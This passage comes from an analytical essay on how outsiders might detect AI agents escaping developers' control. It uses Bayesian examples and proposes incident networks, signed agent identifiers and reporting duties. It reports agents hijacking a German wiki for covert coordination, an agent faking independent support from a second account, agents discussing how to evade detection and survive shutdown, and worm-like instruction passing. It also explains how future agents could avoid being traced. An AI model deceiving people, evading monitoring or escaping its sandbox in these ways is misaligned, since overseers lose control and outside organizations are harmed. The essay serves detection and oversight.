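Suppose a site shuts down in 60% of accident months and 20% of normal ones, so a shutdown has a ratio of 3. Nobody sees the shutdown directly. An outsider watches for three signs of it: a drop in load at the substation, cool equipment in a thermal image, and no vapor above the cooling towers. Each appears in 90% of months with a shutdown and 5% of months without. A single sign has a ratio of

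(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.56/0.22 ≈ 2.5

Multiplying three of these ratios gives about 16.5, which would raise the chance of an accident from 1% to 14%. The correct ratio for seeing all three together is

(0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.05³) / (0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.05³) ≈ 3.0

and the chance rises to only 2.9%. After the first sign, the other two mostly confirm that the site is off. They say nothing about why. A hundred more signs of the same kind could not push the ratio above 3, because that is what certain knowledge of a shutdown would be worth.

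Silence has a similar limit. Suppose that 30% of accidents reach other organizations, and that 20 organizations are watching and report nothing. The other 70% of accidents stay inside the developer's systems, where none of the 20 could see them. So however many organizations watch, and however well, their silence cannot reduce the odds of an accident to less than 0.7 times what they were. Multiplying the odds by 0.7 once for each organization would wrongly give a factor of 0.7²⁰, or less than a thousandth, and make an accident seem almost impossible.

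Agents can also fake independent support. After the GitHub user in the UK test called the code malware, the agent used a second account to defend it. A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it timed the post to look like independent feedback. The agent controlled both accounts that supported the code, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

Attribution has the same difficulty. On the German wiki, the agents' names and their Azure addresses together were little stronger as evidence than either alone, because a single hoaxer could have faked both.

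### Reasons to expect better detection

The September searches are the best evidence that outsiders can get better at detecting accidents. The volunteer group Swarmchasers now searches for agents' traces, and Sydney Von Arx, who helped find the wiki, leads an AI safety nonprofit, Nightingale. The two groups are the closest thing to a standing network like the Ring of Five, which tracked the ruthenium cloud, but they have no agreed measurements and no access to private logs. According to Axios, most of Swarmchasers' finds consist of a handful of posts, and nobody has independently confirmed much of what the group has found.

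A larger network could connect the organizations that already see odd behavior. Within days, a shared list of times, account names and unusual strings might have linked some of the traces that agents left on different sites between May 11 and 13. The number of reports might also have been manageable. If 1,000 websites each reported one odd event every 1,000 days, the network would receive one report a day on average. Members would have to agree on what counts as odd and how to share logs without exposing ordinary visitors.

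A network could have raised suspicion in May but probably could not have identified OpenAI with confidence. That would be easier if agents identified themselves. In 2026 some did so by accident, when hundreds of RubyGems packages had "oai" in their names and fifteen listed it as their author. Anyone can type those letters, so a useful identifier would need a cryptographic signature, which a website could check against the developer's published key. A valid signature would show who ran the agent, unless someone had stolen the key. A missing one would prove little, since an agent that had escaped its sandbox might not sign.

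Website operators also have to tell agents from the bots that visit for ordinary reasons. Wikimedia was already working on this, as Petrillo and Müller told a meeting of internet engineers in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. But the foundation found OpenAI's agents only after the German wiki had shown it what to look for, which suggests that general measurements of bot traffic won't replace a description of the agents being sought.

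Incident databases could hold such descriptions, but the OECD's isn't yet reliable enough. At least three of its entries cover the German wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* puts the events in spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has them starting in May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the wiki with the attack on Hugging Face. The summaries are AI-generated and appear alongside lists of press articles. Anyone using the database to count accidents could count this one three times, in three different years. Someone looking for activity that matched the RubyGems flood of May 2026 would have searched the wrong dates. Entries from the affected organizations, with logs and exact times, would be far more useful.

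Developers are also monitoring their models more closely. *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, by White, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to Australian members of parliament for the breach. He told them that new monitoring lets staff stop training at once if a model uses the internet in ways it should not. Such monitoring could shorten delays like the 54 days OpenAI may have taken to discover the break-in, but not delays in reporting, such as the further 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia.

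After the July break-in, the US congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents, regular independent testing and international cooperation, according to The National (2026). The Australian government set up a taskforce after the Medicare breach and may introduce an AI safety law in 2027. A duty to report accidents within days would help outsiders more than most of the sensors discussed so far, but only for accidents that the developer has noticed and admits to.

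### Reasons to expect worse

As more agents do legitimate work on the web, activity that is now unusual will become more common, and the same signs will be weaker evidence. In May and June 2026, more than 15,000 machine-written edits on a nearly inactive wiki were extraordinary. If such activity becomes ten times as common for harmless reasons, an intrusion that used to occur in 0.1% of normal months might occur in 1%, and the 75% in the worked example would fall to 23%.

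Better isolation will also remove outside evidence. OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access after the July break-in. These are good changes, but fewer of the remaining accidents will reach an outsider's computers. If the share of accidents that leave a traceable intrusion falls from 30% to 5%, a quiet month lowers the chance that an accident happened from 1% to only 0.95%. Some people at OpenAI told Mills that they regard the Hugging Face break-in as a one-off. If better controls produce a long silence, outsiders will have trouble telling whether accidents have stopped or have only stopped reaching outside computers.

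Agents may become harder to follow. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* describes messages in which agents discussed how to avoid detection and keep communicating after a shutdown. It also reports that OpenAI's new Astra model could evade human monitoring. The agents of May and June were careless compared with what they discussed. They used recognizable names, repeated the same phrases and often wrote on wikis that save all but the shortest edits. Most of the public attribution relied on those habits. A later model could drop them without becoming better at hacking, for instance if its training data included the reports on how earlier agents were caught.

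An accident that spread by itself would be easier to notice. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, argues that the agents that left each other instructions inside OpenAI had shown the two halves of a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. Green worries that personal agents could pass on such instructions through email or shared documents. Thousands of people might then see similar odd behavior within days, much as many laboratories detected the ruthenium cloud. But each victim would trace the message to another victim's agent, and the developer or person who started it could be many steps further back.
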